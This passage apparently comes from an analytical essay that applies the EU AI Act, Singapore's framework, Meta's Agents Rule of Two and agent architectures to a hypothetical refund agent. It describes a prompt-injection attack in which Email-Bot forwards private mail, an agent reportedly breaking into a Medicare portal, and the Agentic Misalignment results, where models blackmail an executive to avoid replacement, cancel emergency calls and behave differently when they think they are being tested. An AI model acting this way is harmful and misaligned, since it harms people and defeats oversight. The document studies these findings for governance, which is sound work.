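| 9 | Map all other relevant laws | Use the inventory |
| 10 | Assess and declare conformity | Most Annex III providers can do this themselves |
| 11 | Monitor the system after release | Look for changes in behaviour and report serious incidents |

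The answer to step 0 depends on where the provider draws the system's boundary. Helper agents that work only inside the main agent could be parts of one system, while helpers sold separately could each need their own assessment.

Steps 3 to 7, 10 and 11 mainly implement duties for high-risk systems, so the refund agent's provider could treat much of their content as good practice. The order is slightly misleading because the inventory, which Nannini and colleagues call the foundation of compliance, comes in step 9, long after classification. A provider can't classify a system without knowing what it does and to whom, so the provider should start the inventory before step 2. The deadlines for high-risk systems are also out of date, because the sequence dates from April 2026.

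### Changing one action or domain

Small changes to the refund agent can create large new duties.

| Change | Why it matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks people who apply for jobs at the shop | Recruitment is on the Annex III list | High-risk; stricter rules on bias and automated decisions |
| It assigns escalated complaints according to employees' past performance | It now makes decisions about workers | Possibly high-risk |
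| A bank uses it to judge whether people can repay a mortgage | It evaluates creditworthiness | High-risk |
| It publishes replies to reviews on an online marketplace | It operates on a platform | The Digital Services Act may apply |
| Its supplier sells it as a program that shops install | It is now a product with a network connection | The Cyber Resilience Act applies |

Ranking applicants is the clearest high-risk case in the table, although it uses the same language model as paying refunds and may require fewer powers, since the agent only has to read CVs and record scores. Scoring CVs counts as high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision, according to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines.

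The change to escalation is easier to miss because the agent could already escalate complaints, so its list of actions stays the same. But if it stops passing each complaint to the next free employee and starts choosing the one with the best record, it allocates work by past performance. Simon and colleagues report that under the draft, giving shifts to the most punctual workers is a high-risk use, but trivial decisions such as who gets which office are not. Assigning a few complaints may be trivial too, unless the number of complaints an employee handles affects their pay. To notice the problem, an analyst has to record how the agent chooses an employee and what depends on that choice.

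According to Simon and colleagues, the draft concentrates on credit for services that people need to take part in society, such as mortgages and basic bank accounts, and doesn't count premium credit cards as essential. A refund agent that checked whether customers could afford a coffee machine before offering it in instalments would be a doubtful case.

A change of use can also shift the provider's duties to someone else. Suppose a supplier sells the agent only for refunds, and the shop decides on its own to use it on job applicants. If this new purpose makes the system high-risk, the shop may take on the obligations of a provider. It would then have to assess the system's conformity, although it didn't build the system and may know little about its underlying model.

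### When nobody planned the steps

Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego, whose comparison of legal definitions came up earlier, argue that the Act's reliance on an intended purpose is its basic flaw. An agent finds its own path to an objective by acting, looking at the result and acting again. Since nobody programmed that path, they conclude that the original developer can't foresee any of the intermediate actions. If they are right, providers can't know the fixed purpose and foreseeable misuse that the Act requires them to describe.

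The number of possible paths supports part of this argument. If an agent chooses among k tools at each of n steps, the number of possible sequences is

kⁿ

If the refund agent chooses among three actions at each of ten steps, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. With 20 actions, it would have about 10 trillion. A provider can't test that many, even if it ignores the different texts and amounts that each action could involve.

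However, an agent's purpose can stay fixed while its steps vary. The Act defines the intended purpose as a use in a certain context, and "settling complaints for online shops" fits that definition whatever steps the agent takes. Osmond and Jego's argument is stronger when a step changes the use itself. If a shop tells an agent to reduce fraudulent claims and the agent starts scoring each customer's honesty, that scoring is a new use that nobody intended or assessed.

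A provider can limit the actions an agent may take even if it can't predict which sequence of actions the agent will choose. Suppose ordinary code in the payment tool adds up all refunds on an order and blocks any payment that would take the total above €200. Then no sequence of actions through that tool can pay out more than €200 on one order. The provider doesn't have to examine the 59,049 sequences, because the limit holds for all of them.

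Osmond and Jego partly accept this. Discussing British guidance, they write that an agent's purpose is strictly bound by its system prompt and the tools it can access, and that excessive access to personal data results from a developer's failure to restrict it. They are right about the tools, but I think they overestimate how reliably the prompt limits the agent. Nannini and colleagues point out that a model told not to delete files may still delete them. They want providers to enforce such limits in the interface between the model and its tools. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can read the inbox but can't send or delete anything.

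This reply is limited because an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, for example by paying €200 on each of a thousand false claims. The reply also holds only if the provider knows which tools the agent has, and some agents find and connect to new tools while running. The Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but a provider cannot sign one in advance with the unknown operator of a tool the agent finds later. The provider's assessment may then no longer match the tools the agent uses. For a high-risk system, the safest solution is to prohibit new tools until someone has assessed them.

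Nannini and colleagues distinguish a model from the system built on it, so a company that takes a freely available model, adds a loop around it and connects it to a live database would normally be the system's provider under the Act. Osmond and Jego also object that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down in this case, but the Act handles it better than they suggest. Nannini and colleagues agree that the provider is harder to identify when different companies supply the model, the surrounding software and the final settings, because several of them may qualify as providers at once.

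### Behavioural drift

An agent's behaviour can change even while its actions stay within set limits. A provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, and a "substantial modification" afterwards can require a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition works well for a software update, which has a date and an author, but less well for an agent that gradually becomes more generous with refunds as it accumulates memories of past ones.

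Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Refund agent | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation that the provider foresaw and tested | It looks up a new version of the returns policy | No |
| Learning that alters the model after release | Its provider retrains it every week on recent complaints | Possibly, unless the first assessment covered it |
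| Emergent drift | Its notes slowly make it refuse fewer claims | The hardest case |

In the last case, the model's weights may never change. The policy π(a | h) stays the same, but the history h accumulates old notes, so the agent answers the same complaint differently. Behavioural drift in this sense is broader than the goal drift Arike and colleagues measured, because the agent may still be pursuing its assigned goal.

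The provider also has to distinguish drift in the agent from chance and from changes in the claims it receives. Suppose the agent refused 20% of claims in January and 15% in July. Customers may have sent better claims in July. To check, the provider could save a copy of the agent's memory, tools and settings each month and run the same old claims through the January and July copies. If the January copy refuses 20 of 100 claims and the July copy refuses 15, the difference could easily be chance. If they refuse 400 and 300 of 2,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the agent has probably changed.

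Without saved copies, the provider can't make this comparison. A provider that can't tell whether its system still behaves as it did when assessed can't show that oversight, accuracy and monitoring remain adequate. Nannini and colleagues therefore conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They recommend regular snapshots, continuous comparison with the original behaviour, automatic alerts and a written procedure for deciding when a change requires a new assessment.

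This conclusion applies only to high-risk systems whose drift the provider can't trace, so it doesn't prohibit agents with memory. Nannini and colleagues called it the current legal position in April 2026. The requirements for Annex III uses have been postponed to December 2027, which gives providers time to build the necessary records.

The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment. A provider might write that an agent's memory could move its refusal rate to anywhere between 15% and 25%, without knowing where in that range it would settle. Nannini and colleagues consider it unsettled whether documenting such a range is enough for the change to count as foreseen. The answer should probably depend on what the range allows. A small change in how often an agent refuses refunds is much easier to accept than the same change in how often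 it rejects job applicants from one ethnic group, even if the average rejection rate stays constant.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's approach gives more weight to what an agent can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations that deploy agents to limit risks in advance, make people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly.

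The framework separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions available to the agent, given its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. Autonomy is a useful addition to the three-part description, which has no separate entry for it. For example, two refund agents may have the same payment tool, but one follows a detailed procedure and waits for approval, while the other uses its own judgment and a person checks its payments only afterwards.

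IMDA suggests limiting an agent's action-space by confining it to an isolated test environment, connecting it only to internal systems, or letting it read data but not change it. An agent that controls a computer and browser needs particular care, because it can do almost anything a person could do with them.

If the shop raised the refund limit from €200 to €20,000, the agent's classification under the EU's AI Act would probably stay the same, since it would still be settling complaints. Under Singapore's framework, however, the shop should reassess the agent, because the scope and reversibility of its actions are among the main risk factors. If the agent instead ranked job applicants but couldn't contact them or change any records, its action-space would be small, but the EU would classify it as high-risk. A shop therefore has good reason to use both approaches, since relying on only one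 could lead it to underestimate a danger.

Under the framework, organisations should also allocate responsibilities clearly, both internally and with outside suppliers. In the shop, this could mean recording who sets the refund limit, who approves exceptions and who calls the supplier when the agent misbehaves. IMDA acknowledges that people can't watch every step an agent takes, so it recommends requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

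Human approval is only useful if the person considers the request. People tend to trust automated suggestions too much (automation bias), so IMDA suggests monitoring how often they overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If an employee approves 498 of 500 refunds and spends three seconds on each, they are exercising very little judgment. The high approval rate alone wouldn't prove this, because the agent might be right in all 498 cases. The response time is more worrying, because nobody can read an order record in three seconds.

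### The Agents Rule of Two

A legal inventory examines an agent's actions one by one, but some dangers arise only from combinations. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a security guideline about these. It identifies three properties that an agent can have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (that is, alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

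The rule allows an agent to have at most two of these properties within one session. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and must be supervised by a person or through another reliable check. The rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection until there is a dependable way to detect and refuse it.

Meta's main example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which reads incoming mail, has access to the user's inbox and can send messages. An attacker sends a spam email that contains an instruction to collect private messages and forward them. Email-Bot reads the instruction (A), finds the messages (B) and sends them to the attacker (C). Removing any one property breaks the chain:

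| Remaining properties | Restriction on Email-Bot | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The malicious instruction never reaches it |
| A and C | It has no access to real private data | It has nothing valuable to send |
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person approves the draft | The private messages don't reach the attacker |

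Each restriction makes the assistant less useful in a different way. A person who gets a lot of mail from strangers would probably prefer to approve drafts, while someone who only exchanges mail with colleagues could easily accept a list of trusted senders.

An agent may also switch properties during a session, but the order matters. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet with A and C, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any malicious text from the internet is still in the model's context, and the agent could send out data from the internal systems if it regained its connection.

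The refund agent reads customers' messages, has access to order records and can pay out money, so it has all three properties and needs supervision under the rule. The shop could have a person approve every payment, but code that checks each refund against the order record might also count as a reliable check. The code would have to check replies as well, since an agent that can't make a false payment could still send one customer's address to another.

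In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority adopted a version of the rule to judge agents' privacy risks. Nannini and colleagues trace the idea to Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a warning against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta broadened the last item to include any change of state, so its rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything.

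Willison objected that this broader rule still allows an agent to both read untrusted text and change things, which may cause harm even if the agent can't access anything private. For example, a shop might let an agent with no access to customer data read public comments and post replies from the shop's account. A malicious comment could make the agent publish insults or a false safety warning.

Whether this example satisfies the rule depends on whether the shop's public account counts as a sensitive system. Meta's property B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so if the account is sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta's example of an agent with only A and C works in a test environment, where the agent's actions have no meaningful effect. Treating the account as sensitive answers Willison's objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because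 almost any system worth changing could then count as sensitive. A developer who thinks of B only as private data would wrongly conclude that the agent is safe to run unsupervised.

Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. An agent that satisfies it can still make mistakes or have more privileges than it needs, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also assumes that the developer determines which properties an agent has. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal reportedly accessed data without permission, so an agent that starts with only A and C may acquire B by itself.

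The rule doesn't consider an agent's goals, so it gives the same result for an agent that protects customers' privacy and one that aims to sell their addresses, provided both have the same inputs, access and actions. This is an advantage against prompt injection, because an attacker's instruction can replace a good goal with a bad one, and a developer can check an agent's connections much more easily than its actual goals. But an agent with only trusted inputs can satisfy the rule and still use its access to pursue a harmful goal of its own.

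## Richer models of agents and what they add

Legal inventories and the Agents Rule of Two describe an agent by its connections and powers, but they don't describe how it gets from, for example, a customer's message to a payment. Other models are meant to describe that step by naming internal parts, such as beliefs or memories, or by grading the agent on several scales.

A customer writes that a €60 kettle hasn't arrived. The order record shows that the courier lost the parcel, so the refund agent decides to pay. Before it does, the record changes to show that the courier has found the parcel and expects to deliver it tomorrow. The three-part description of goals, inputs and actions lists the record as an input and the payment as an action, but it doesn't show whether the agent will check the record again before paying.

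### From reflex agents to learning agents

Russell and Norvig build up their agent programs by adding components to a very simple one.

| Kind of agent | What it adds | In the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Rules that respond to the latest input | Pays because the message contains "hasn't arrived" |
| Model-based reflex | A stored estimate of the state of the world | Changes its estimate from "lost" to "found" |
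| Goal-based | A goal, and predictions of what each action leads to | Predicts that the customer would get both the kettle and the money |
| Utility-based | A number for how good each outcome is | Weighs a day's delay against a needless payment |
| Learning | Parts that improve the other parts | Rechecks records more often after several needless payments |

A simple reflex agent works only if the latest input contains everything the decision depends on. For example, a vacuum cleaner might be able to detect dirt but not its own position. If its rule is to move left whenever the floor is clean, and it starts on the left-hand square, it will try to move left forever. Choosing a direction at random gets it to the other square in two steps on average, but remembering where it has been would be better. Similarly, when a customer writes "Any news?", the message contains none of the information a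 simple reflex refund agent needs.

To keep its estimate up to date, a model-based agent needs information about how the world changes by itself and what its actions do. Here, that includes the facts that lost parcels sometimes turn up and that paying a refund doesn't stop a delivery.

When the rules permit both paying and waiting, a utility function helps the agent choose between them, but goals don't, because they only separate success from failure. Let p be the probability that the parcel arrives tomorrow, and suppose that a customer who gets both the kettle and the money keeps both. Paying now then wastes €60 × p on average, or €54 if p = 0.9. If making the customer wait costs the shop €10 in goodwill, the agent should wait whenever p is above 1/6.

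Russell and Norvig describe the utility function as an agent's internal version of the performance measure. An agent that maximises its utility function is rational by the performance measure only if the two agree. An agent can also be rational without a utility function, as the three-line vacuum program shows.

The 1995 edition listed only the first four kinds of agent. The later edition explains how to turn any of them into a learning agent, which has four parts. The performance element chooses actions, and the learning element modifies it. A critic compares the results with a fixed standard outside the agent, and a problem generator suggests experiments. In the textbook's example, a taxi swerves across three lanes, the critic registers the other drivers' swearing, and the learning element makes a rule against the manoeuvre. For the refund agent, the shop's accountants could act as the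 critic. The problem generator might suggest waiting a day on some low-value claims to find out how often lost parcels turn up.

Comparing these types of agent helps show what someone would have to change to make an agent behave differently. If the taxi has a new destination, a goal-based program needs only a new goal, but a reflex program needs new rules for every junction. A shop can redirect a language-model agent by editing one line of its prompt, which makes the agent look goal-based, though the line may only trigger a learned response. A fair test would check whether the edit also changes the agent's behaviour in cases that the line doesn't mention but should affect.

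### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In a 1987 book, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a commitment that persists and shapes later decisions, which makes it more than a combination of beliefs and desires. For example, someone who intends to buy a book has settled, for now, whether to buy it. They can concentrate on how to get to the shop and how to pay, and ignore invitations that clash with the trip.

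*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) turned this idea into a software design based on beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the system's information about its environment, which may be wrong. Desires are its objectives, which may conflict. Intentions are the courses of action it has chosen. The refund agent might believe that the courier lost the parcel, desire both to compensate customers and to avoid needless payments, and intend to pay €60.

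The reason for storing intentions is that thinking takes time. Classical decision theory tells an agent to choose again whenever something changes, but the world may change again during the calculation. An ordinary program carries on to the end whatever happens, which would mean paying for a parcel that has turned up. Rao and Georgeff's system instead keeps its intentions until certain conditions end them. It repeats this cycle:

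1. It reads the latest events and generates options, such as paying or escalating.
2. It chooses among them and adds the choice to its intentions.
3. It carries out the next step of an intention, if one is due.
4. It collects new events.
5. It drops intentions and desires that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible.

Suppose the customer has to confirm a card number before the agent can pay, and in step 4 the agent learns that the parcel has turned up in the meantime. What the agent does in step 5 depends on how it stored its intention. It keeps the intention if it stored "pay €60", since that is still possible, but drops it if it stored "compensate the customer for a lost parcel", since the parcel is no longer lost and that has become impossible.

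An agent's behaviour also depends on its kind of commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its intention, so it pays the refund. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and gives up intentions that they rule out. An open-minded agent also responds to changes in its desires, for example if the shop decides it would rather send replacements than refunds. An earlier paper, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), describes Cohen and Levesque's "fanatically" committed agent, which keeps its goals until it believes that it has achieved them or can't achieve them.

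Rao and Georgeff don't recommend one kind of commitment for every purpose. In OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the part that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to its order, even if the wind changed, until it believed that every aircraft had landed or that the next one couldn't arrive on time.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed a way to decide when to reconsider a plan. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, so the agent spends no time on them. An override mechanism lets the agent consider certain important options anyway. The refund agent plans to pay now, so it would consider waiting for the delivery only if a changed courier record triggered an override. Overrides need to trigger often enough that the agent catches changes that should alter its plan, but not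 so often that it reconsiders constantly.

A shop can estimate whether one more check before paying a refund is worthwhile. If the record changes between the decision and the payment in 1 of 200 cases, and each needless payment costs €60, the check saves an average of €0.30 per refund, so it is worth making if it costs less than that.

Belief-desire-intention models address what will make an agent abandon a plan, which a list of its inputs and actions cannot show. They may also help to describe failures in newer systems. For example, the investment agents that recognised the correct goal but kept the shares they had inherited may have done so because an old intention persisted after the goal changed.

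### CoALA

Designers wrote every plan for Rao and Georgeff's agents by hand, whereas a language model can produce new plans as it runs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) adapted older models of the mind to agents built on language models. Its CoALA framework describes an agent by its memories, its actions and its decision-making procedure.

| Memory | Contents | In the refund agent | Can the agent write to it? |
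|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Information in use for the current decision | The complaint, the courier's status, the current goal | Yes |
| Episodic | Earlier experiences | Past conversations with this customer | Yes |
| Semantic | General knowledge | The product list and returns policy | No |
| Procedural | Skills | The model's weights and the scaffold's code | No |

The last column follows Sumers and colleagues' example of a retail assistant that helps customers find products. It can save new conversations but can't alter the stock list or its own code. Other agents can change their own code. Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, writes new skills as code and stores them for later use.

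CoALA's external actions include replying and paying. Its internal actions are retrieval (copying information from long-term memory into working memory), reasoning (updating working memory) and learning (writing to long-term memory). In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it.

In the kettle case, the agent might retrieve the returns policy, propose paying, waiting or escalating, and predict the result of each. It then selects waiting and tells the customer that the parcel should come tomorrow. In the next cycle, it might save a note that this courier sometimes finds lost parcels. Many agents skip some of these steps. ReAct, a well-known early design, reasons about the situation and then proposes a single action, with no separate evaluation. Such an agent could pay for the kettle without considering whether to wait.

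CoALA lets an analyst describe what an agent can change about itself, which a list of actions on the environment leaves out. Sumers and colleagues consider changes to procedural memory much riskier than new episodic or semantic memories, because procedural changes can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

Distinguishing kinds of memory is less useful if the software treats them all alike. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA separates semantic from episodic memory but gives no separate rules for updating each. A fact should remain until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it leads to a lasting lesson. For the refund agent, the length of the return period is a fact, and yesterday's generous refund is an experience. An agent that stores both in the same way may treat the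 generous refund as policy.

Future models might also do more of this work internally. Sumers and colleagues imagine a model that keeps its whole memory in a very long context, or one that simulates the decision cycle in its neurons without writing anything down. They consider such extremes unlikely soon, but suggest that CoALA could still guide a search for the corresponding circuits. An auditor would need tools for examining the network, because there would be no separate memory files to read.

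### Dividing an agent among several suppliers

CoALA places its memories and decision procedure inside one agent. An analyst can instead divide agency into goals, situational awareness (knowing the relevant facts), planning capacity and implementation capacity (the means to carry out a plan), then ask whether different systems could supply them.

People often divide these functions. A patient may supply the goal of getting well and take the medicine, while a doctor diagnoses the illness and plans the treatment. The executor of a will uses their own knowledge and planning to pursue someone else's goals. In the refund agent, the shop supplies the goal, the courier and the order database supply most of the situational awareness, the language model plans, and the payment tool carries out the plan.

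Suppose the agent pays because the order database hasn't recorded the courier's update. The plan was reasonable given the information it had, and a better language model might make the same one, so the shop should fix the connection to the courier first. This approach shows which supplier the shop would need to replace or correct, whereas a single list of inputs and actions may not.

It is also unclear whether a system can supply plans without having goals of its own. People can do something like this. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would break in without wanting to steal anything. But a developer might give a planning system hidden aims on purpose, or training a strong general planner might produce some by accident. For example, there would be some reason to suspect hidden aims in a refund planner from a company that earns a fee on every payment.

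The functions may also be hard to separate. Asking the courier for news is a plan to improve situational awareness, and the goal determines which news matters. A shop can replace a payment tool without changing the model, but it can't remove the model's ability to plan without also affecting what the model knows about couriers.

### Grading how an agent adapts

Miehling and colleagues use levels instead of separate suppliers, and grade each of their three conditions for agency on its own. The table applies their levels to the kettle case.

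| Condition | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action generation | Reactive: responds to the latest message | Stateful: uses a summary of the case so far | Epistemic: draws on flexible knowledge of customers and couriers |
| Outcome model | Association: has learned that such complaints usually end in refunds | Intervention: predicts what paying now would cause | Counterfactual: works out what would have happened if it had waited |
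| Adaptation | Contextual: acts differently because the record changed | Parametric: adjusts its weights after mistakes | Reflective: reconsiders how it learns |

A language model is rated as stateful, associative and contextual. A self-driving car gets the same grades except for its outcome model, which reaches the level of intervention because it represents how steering and braking affect the car's position. A robotic gripper also reaches the middle level for adaptation if it updates its own parameters after failed grasps. All these grades concern the means to a given goal, and none requires a system to choose its own goals.

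The associative grade is the most doubtful. A language model can often explain what would have happened if the shop had waited a day, but a good explanation doesn't show that such reasoning guided the decision. The grade also dates from 2025 and covers a language model alone, so a current model with tools may deserve a different one.

The scheme is useful because it separates the reasons why an agent might cope with a new situation. For example, if the shop's refund tool starts issuing store credit, an agent that relies on association may keep using it because refunds followed such complaints in the past, while an agent that predicts the results of its actions has a reason to stop.

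### A profile with four dimensions

Regulators usually need to compare agents rather than predict one decision. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a profile for this purpose. It grades an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks). They don't require an agent to have mental states like a person's.

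The last row of the table applies their scales to the refund agent.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Refund agent | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |

The refund agent's level of autonomy depends on how one describes its escalations. At level 3, a system does most tasks itself but needs human input for critical decisions. At level 4, it handles everything in certain circumstances, and people take over in all others. Both descriptions fit an agent that pays refunds of up to €200 and passes larger claims to staff.

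The refund agent's efficacy is harder to grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by how much control an agent has and what kind of environment it acts in. An agent with limited control gets a grade of 1 in a simulation, 2 in a "mediated" environment, where people have to turn its outputs into effects, and 3 in a physical one. The refund agent moves real money without anyone's help but doesn't handle physical objects, so it fits none of these categories well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades initial heuristics and suggest adding factors such as speed, scale and reversibility. For software that acts through payment systems and databases, those factors may matter more than whether the environment is physical.

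They also suggest measuring control by empowerment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Empowerment in bits has no fixed upper limit, so this scale would require choosing a maximum first.

This profile is meant to show how much oversight the agent needs, and of what kind. It can't predict whether the agent will pay for the kettle. Periodic reviews may be enough for an agent with little autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to intervene. Simple goals are also easier to check. Anyone can compare a refund with the amount on the receipt, but it is much harder to judge whether the agent correctly balanced the customer's patience, the courier's promise and the shop's costs.

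An agent's profile can change even if its underlying model stays the same. Tools can increase an agent's efficacy, and memory can let it pursue more complex goals. The same model might score higher for generality in a general assistant than in the refund agent, whose scaffold limits it to handling complaints.

"Autonomy" has more than one meaning. In 1995, Russell and Norvig called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Their counterexample is a dung beetle that continues the motions of plugging its nest after someone has taken away its ball of dung. An unsupervised refund agent that applied fixed rules and ignored the courier's news would have little autonomy in this sense, but plenty in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agentic products, also uses the word for automation without a human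 in the loop. It has six headings, including legal matters, evaluation and safety, so it can record facts about a product that a score from 0 to 5 would not convey.

### Simplicity against detail

| Model | Components | What one must know about the inside | What one can check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part description | Goals, inputs, actions | Nothing, unless "goal" means the pursued goal | Instructions, permissions, logs of inputs |
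| Reflex to learning agents | Rules, world model, goal, utility function, learning parts | Which parts the program contains | Whether earlier inputs and new goals change its behaviour |
| Belief-desire-intention | Beliefs, desires, intentions | How it stores plans and what makes it drop them | Whether news during a task changes its course |
| CoALA | Four memories, internal and external actions, decision cycle | Scaffold code, memory files and, for some skills, the weights | External actions; effects of earlier conversations |
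| Four functions | Goals, awareness, planning, implementation | Which component does what | Suppliers and connections; effects of replacing one |
| Graded functional agency | Action generation, outcome model, adaptation | What kind of outcome model it uses | Whether it adapts to changed effects |
| Four-dimension profile | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Usually little | Powers, supervision, range of tasks |

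The simple description is useful because people without access to the model can check most of it. For example, a shop manager can try to refund €201 on a test account, and a regulator can ask to see the result. Most of the description also still holds if the shop replaces the language model.

Claims about internal parts are harder to check. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a belief such as "parcel lost". Rao and Georgeff point out that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions needn't contain a separate data structure for each. Russell and Norvig note that any rational agent behaves as if it maximises a utility function, so such behaviour doesn't show that the agent contains one. Describing an agent as if it had these parts is a form of Dennett's intentional stance. This can improve predictions, but an auditor who took the description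 literally might approve a system because it has a file called "beliefs", even if the model ignores that file.

The evidence from inside networks is mixed. The map that probes recovered in the grid experiments is something like a belief, but the researchers couldn't easily isolate it as a separate part of the network.

Separate parts are useful when engineers build them into the agent. In one air-combat simulation, pilots' tactics were originally written as rules in the programming language Fortran. After developers replaced these rules with explicit plans, changing a tactic took less than a day instead of two months. Language-model agents also have some parts that people can read, since a scaffold may store plans, notes and permissions in ordinary files. Sumers and colleagues contrast this readable code with the model's opaque weights. People can therefore inspect the software to check what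 an agent can write to its memory, but they can usually only hypothesise about what the model believes.

Outsiders can't try every input history, but they can still use such hypotheses to decide what to test. For example, the idea of intentions suggests a fairly small experiment. The shop could run 100 simulated cases in which the order record shows from the start that the courier has found the parcel, and another 100 in which this information arrives after the agent has decided to pay. If the agent pays needlessly in 2 of the first group and 60 of the second, it can evidently use the information but often fails to reconsider. The shop could then make the payment tool recheck the record just before each payment, without knowing whether the model has anything like an intention.

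## When systems with the same description behave differently

Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent's language model with a cheaper one and changes nothing else. The agent's goal, inputs and actions stay the same, but it may treat customers quite differently.

### The fixed-description test

A simple way to find out what a description omits is to hold the stated goal, the inputs and the available actions fixed, change something else, and see whether behaviour still varies. If it does, the cause must be something the description doesn't mention. In the notation of the decision process, the tester compares

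π₁(a | h) with π₂(a | h)

for two systems that receive the same history h and choose from the same set of actions.

In this test, "goal" has to mean the instruction the system receives. If it meant the goal the system pursues, a tester could explain any difference in behaviour by saying the two systems had different goals, and the test would show nothing. Ideally, the inputs also match word for word, because a description lists only kinds of input, such as "customers' messages", and two agents can share a description and still read very different texts.

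Because language models choose partly at random, the tester again needs many runs of each system.

### The *Agentic Misalignment* study

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. It put sixteen models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the researchers told the models to promote American industrial competitiveness. Each model then learned from the emails that the company was abandoning this mission and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The researchers also discouraged milder responses, for example by stating that the company's decision-makers were unavailable.

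Many models threatened to expose the affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The 79% rate was the lowest only among these five models, which were the ones in the study's headline chart, although Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, calls it the lowest rate. iAfrica reports 12% for Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini. Those three received adapted scenarios, so their inputs differed and their rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

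Results varied more in a second scenario, in which the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Willison's blog post about the study, *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces the results for ten models, which ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1. Models from the same developer also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the call in 93% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%. The researchers had excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of calls when it had nothing to gain from the executive's death, so confusion about the tool probably does not explain the results.

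Anthropic called this second scenario "extremely contrived", and the rates are weak evidence of how often such things would happen in ordinary use. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception. But even if the scenario is unrealistic, the comparison between models shows that systems with the same instructions, emails and tools can behave in opposite ways.

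### Believing that the situation is real

The same model also behaved differently depending on whether it judged the situation to be real. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Opus 4 AI Blackmail Behavior Varies by Deployment Scenario* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. Willison explains that the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written in its reasoning. The gap is therefore a correlation, and whatever led the model to call the situation real might also have made it more likely to blackmail.

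A later experiment gives better evidence of cause because the researchers changed a model's internal activity directly, without needing to change the emails or tools. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%.

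It is hard to predict when a model will suspect a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that conflicts between a model's goals and those of humans made Claude 4.5 models more suspicious by a factor of two at most, a smaller increase than expected.

### One prompt and sixteen models

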